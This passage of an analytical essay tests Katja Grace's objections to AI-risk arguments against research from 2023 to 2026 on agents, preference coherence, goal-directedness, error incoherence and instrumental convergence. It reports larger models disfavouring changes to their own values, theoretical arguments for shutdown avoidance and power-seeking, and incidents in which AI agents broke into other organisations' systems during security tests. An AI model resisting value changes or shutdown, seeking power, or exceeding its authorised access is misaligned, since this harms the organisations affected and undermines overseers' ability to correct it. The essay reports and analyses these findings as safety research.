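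Byrnes then asked whether the other systems could stop the zealous one. He saw a tension between two reassuring claims, that ordinary AI systems are safe because they don't do ruthless long-term planning, and that they are powerful and far-sighted enough to anticipate whatever a zealous system might plan. The tension is serious, though not every defence requires far-sighted planning. A lock works without any, and a large number of narrow systems might make many kinds of attack impractical. Whether that would be enough depends on how many zealous systems there are, how capable they are and how much easier attack is than defence. None of the three commenters estimated these.

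These replies would still weaken one of the signs Grace gave of a world in which her objection matters. In that world, a few systems would be at least as agent-like as humans, but they would make up a small part of the economy. If the most goal-directed systems determine the outcome, their small share is not reassuring.

After the replies appeared, Grace gave an interview to van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter *Future Matters*. She suggested asking how much of the new cognitive labour from AI will go towards pursuing goals, and how much of that will go towards goals people would prefer to avoid. If the answers were a half and a tenth, for example, 5% of the labour would work against what people want. That would be reassuring if influence were roughly proportional to labour, but Soares and Pilz expect a small number of systems to have most of the influence.

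She also told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the case for risk still needed some measure of how strong the pressures towards agency are. In her experience, people in the rationalist community tended to expect a force to be either zero or infinite. She was unsure how to quantify any of this, and thought it would be far from clear what followed even if someone quantified the economic incentives.

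## Measuring the pressures and the bar, 2023 to 2026

### Demand for agents

In August 2022, the best-known AI products continued text or drew pictures from descriptions, and one of Grace's signs was that demand would mostly stay with such systems. By late 2026, developers were also selling agents, which are models that work towards a given objective, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on earlier results. Agents therefore do much of the high-level strategising that Grace thought buyers would pay for.

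Agents can now handle long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents can complete tasks in its MirrorCode test that would take people weeks. In this test, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Developers also run their models on a very large scale. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including safety tests, training exercises and the logs of subagents, which do part of a task for another agent.

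These figures make Grace's description of the products look dated, but they don't measure the economic pressure. Measuring it would require knowing what share of spending goes to agents and how that share changes as agents become more independent. Low sales in 2022 would not have shown weak demand for reliable agents either, since buyers don't want an agent that loses track of a task halfway through.

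Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has instead proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also check the actions that agents propose and block the dangerous ones. Its commercial success depends on how much customers would mind doing more of the strategising themselves.

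### The consistency of preferences

Coherence, at least in the sense of consistent answers, is easier to measure than demand. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether larger language models have more consistent preferences. They compiled 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer.

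The researchers then looked for circular preferences like those in the money pump. A model answering at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the share was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes.

In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option to which they had assigned the highest utility. This is some evidence that the rankings guide other answers, but the test did not measure whether they guide actions.

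Mazeika and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model as its inconsistencies were repaired, so the trend does not show Grace's coherence pressure. Larger models may be more consistent simply because they understand the questions better. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data explains why larger models' values also resemble one another. The results support a link between capability and consistency, but they don't establish its cause or show how fast any one system would change.

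A common criticism of such tests is that a model's stated preferences shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers. Suppose a model picks the parrot ten times out of ten when it is option A, but only four times out of ten when it is option B. Combined, that is 70%, so the model counts as preferring the parrot, even though the order made a large difference.

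Combining the answers is a sensible way to remove a bias towards whatever comes first. But an agent has to act on each question as it arrives. If the wording affects its choices, a trader who controls the wording may be able to money-pump it, even if its average preferences are consistent.

Larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. But they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which resembles the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

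### Effort and error

A model can have consistent preferences and still make little effort to achieve anything. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort. (Rohin Shah, who wrote the 2018 post on coherence arguments, was one of the authors.) They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculated it as

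goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. The figures are invented, but this was one of the actual tasks.

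Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do with full effort by testing each part of the task separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. They recorded how accurately a model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate.

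They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest and may have come close to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

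The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable. But it covers only goals given in the prompt, and a simple program that always did the best its limited abilities allowed would score 1. Grace's empire-building thermostat differs from an ordinary one mainly in the range of actions it considers, a difference the block tasks can't reveal.

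Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the authors, had argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* records that his post cited Grace's list. For the new study, the researchers generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

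error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers called the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They would expect a low share from a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal and a high share from one that had unpredictable accidents.

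They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions explain only part of this. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer answers were less consistent but about as accurate on average.

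Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems doing complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal.

That conclusion depends heavily on measuring incoherence as variance's share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, so the share is 67%. The larger model counts as more incoherent, although its answers vary less and its average answer is closer to correct.

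*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper's tasks had clear right answers, but Hägele and colleagues worry that bias could come to dominate as a model improves if developers train it towards a poorly chosen objective.

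The three studies' results can't be put on one scale. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without any circular preferences but measure each block only once. Mazeika and colleagues would find its preferences coherent, while Everitt and colleagues would give it a low score for effort. Because single measurements are noisy, its mistakes would also vary from one attempt to the next, so Hägele and colleagues would call its errors incoherent. Grace put a rock at the bottom of her scale, but Hägele and colleagues' measure would rate a rock as highly coherent because its errors never vary.

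Differences in ability make comparison harder still. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model that keeps failing may lack the ability to reach a goal rather than the tendency to pursue it. The study therefore also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. None of these measures comes with a score above which catastrophe becomes likely.

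### Where the danger starts

Philosophers have approached the danger threshold by asking how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Power could help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and the argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. As an example, Thorstad says he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

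A common reply is that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't have such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. A catastrophe would require a system that gave human disempowerment far too little weight, or valued something else enough to outweigh it. As evidence that language models understand competing values, he reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence of how a model will act, since it can reject an obviously monstrous proposal and still behave badly during a long task.

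Thorstad's criticism of the formal arguments is stronger. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. Shutdown leaves only one state, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing that single state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting different sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there.

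A sensible agent might see that Dreamland is little different from being switched off. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of available states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too. Thorstad has shown only that these arguments don't establish that advanced agents would be dangerous, not that such agents would be safe. His paper also makes a threshold based on goal-directedness alone less plausible, because two agents could pursue their goals equally consistently even if only one of them were willing to sacrifice humanity.

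Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a related doubt in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He questioned the assumption that AI models must focus on a single, coherent, narrow goal, and wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found them much more psychologically complex. He still took the risk of power-seeking seriously, but thought the theoretical argument did not prove it inevitable.

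A critic on LessWrong replied that the behaviour of present systems is no refutation, because they are not yet very powerful. The critic argued that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from it, and that even if one were powerful enough, someone else could probably build a stronger system that did seek power.

Another reader defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent that might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, but carry on writing code anyway, because it was trained to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code gets written. This is close to Grace's weak pseudo-agent, except that the system recognises the new route and isn't inclined to take it. The reader admitted that people work in both ways, since experts often act well from trained habit, but nobody could have reached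 the Moon without reasoning backwards from the goal. The critic's argument holds only if systems that reason backwards from a goal are much more powerful on the tasks that matter, and the critic doesn't estimate the difference.

Evaluators have had to judge particular models without an agreed threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the catastrophic risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment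 training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

If METR's judgement is right, low risk is not evidence of low goal-directedness. A weak model can score 1 on the measure that Everitt and colleagues use and still be harmless, because it has little ability to use in pursuing its goal. The judgement therefore supports the view that the danger threshold falls as capability grows, as the comparison between humans and other species had already suggested.

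Capability is also rising quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The danger threshold could therefore fall to the level of goal-directedness systems already have, even if economic demand, training and coherence did not make them any more so.

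AI agents have already caused harm short of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An assigned task, enough skill and a faulty set-up could account for incidents like these, without any general drive for power.

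### Grace's signs in late 2026

The evidence so far settles only a few of Grace's signs.

| Grace's sign | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems do anything like utility maximisation | Borne out, tentatively | The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often made less than full use of their abilities, even on simple tasks. Newer models may differ. |
| Demand is mostly for systems that transform an input | Undecided | Agents are now a major product, but their share of demand is uncertain. |
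| Companies can easily make AI that is not an agent | Undecided | Image generators show that it is easy for some purposes. Bengio's proposal has yet to show that it works for the most demanding ones. |
| Nobody sees an incoherent AI make itself more coherent | Undecided | Mazeika and colleagues compared different models and did not watch for self-repair. |
| Training never produces an agent unexpectedly | Undecided | Developers now train agents deliberately, which makes an accidental one harder to recognise. |
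| Many vaguely agent-like systems exist but cause little trouble | Contradicted in part | There are many such systems, and some have broken into real organisations' computers. None has caused a catastrophe. |
| A few systems are as agent-like as humans, but they are a small part of the economy | Undecided | Agents can do some tasks that take people weeks, but this measures ability and not how agent-like they are. |
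| Safety concerns turn people away from goal-directed systems | Contradicted so far | Developers have continued to build and sell more capable agents. |
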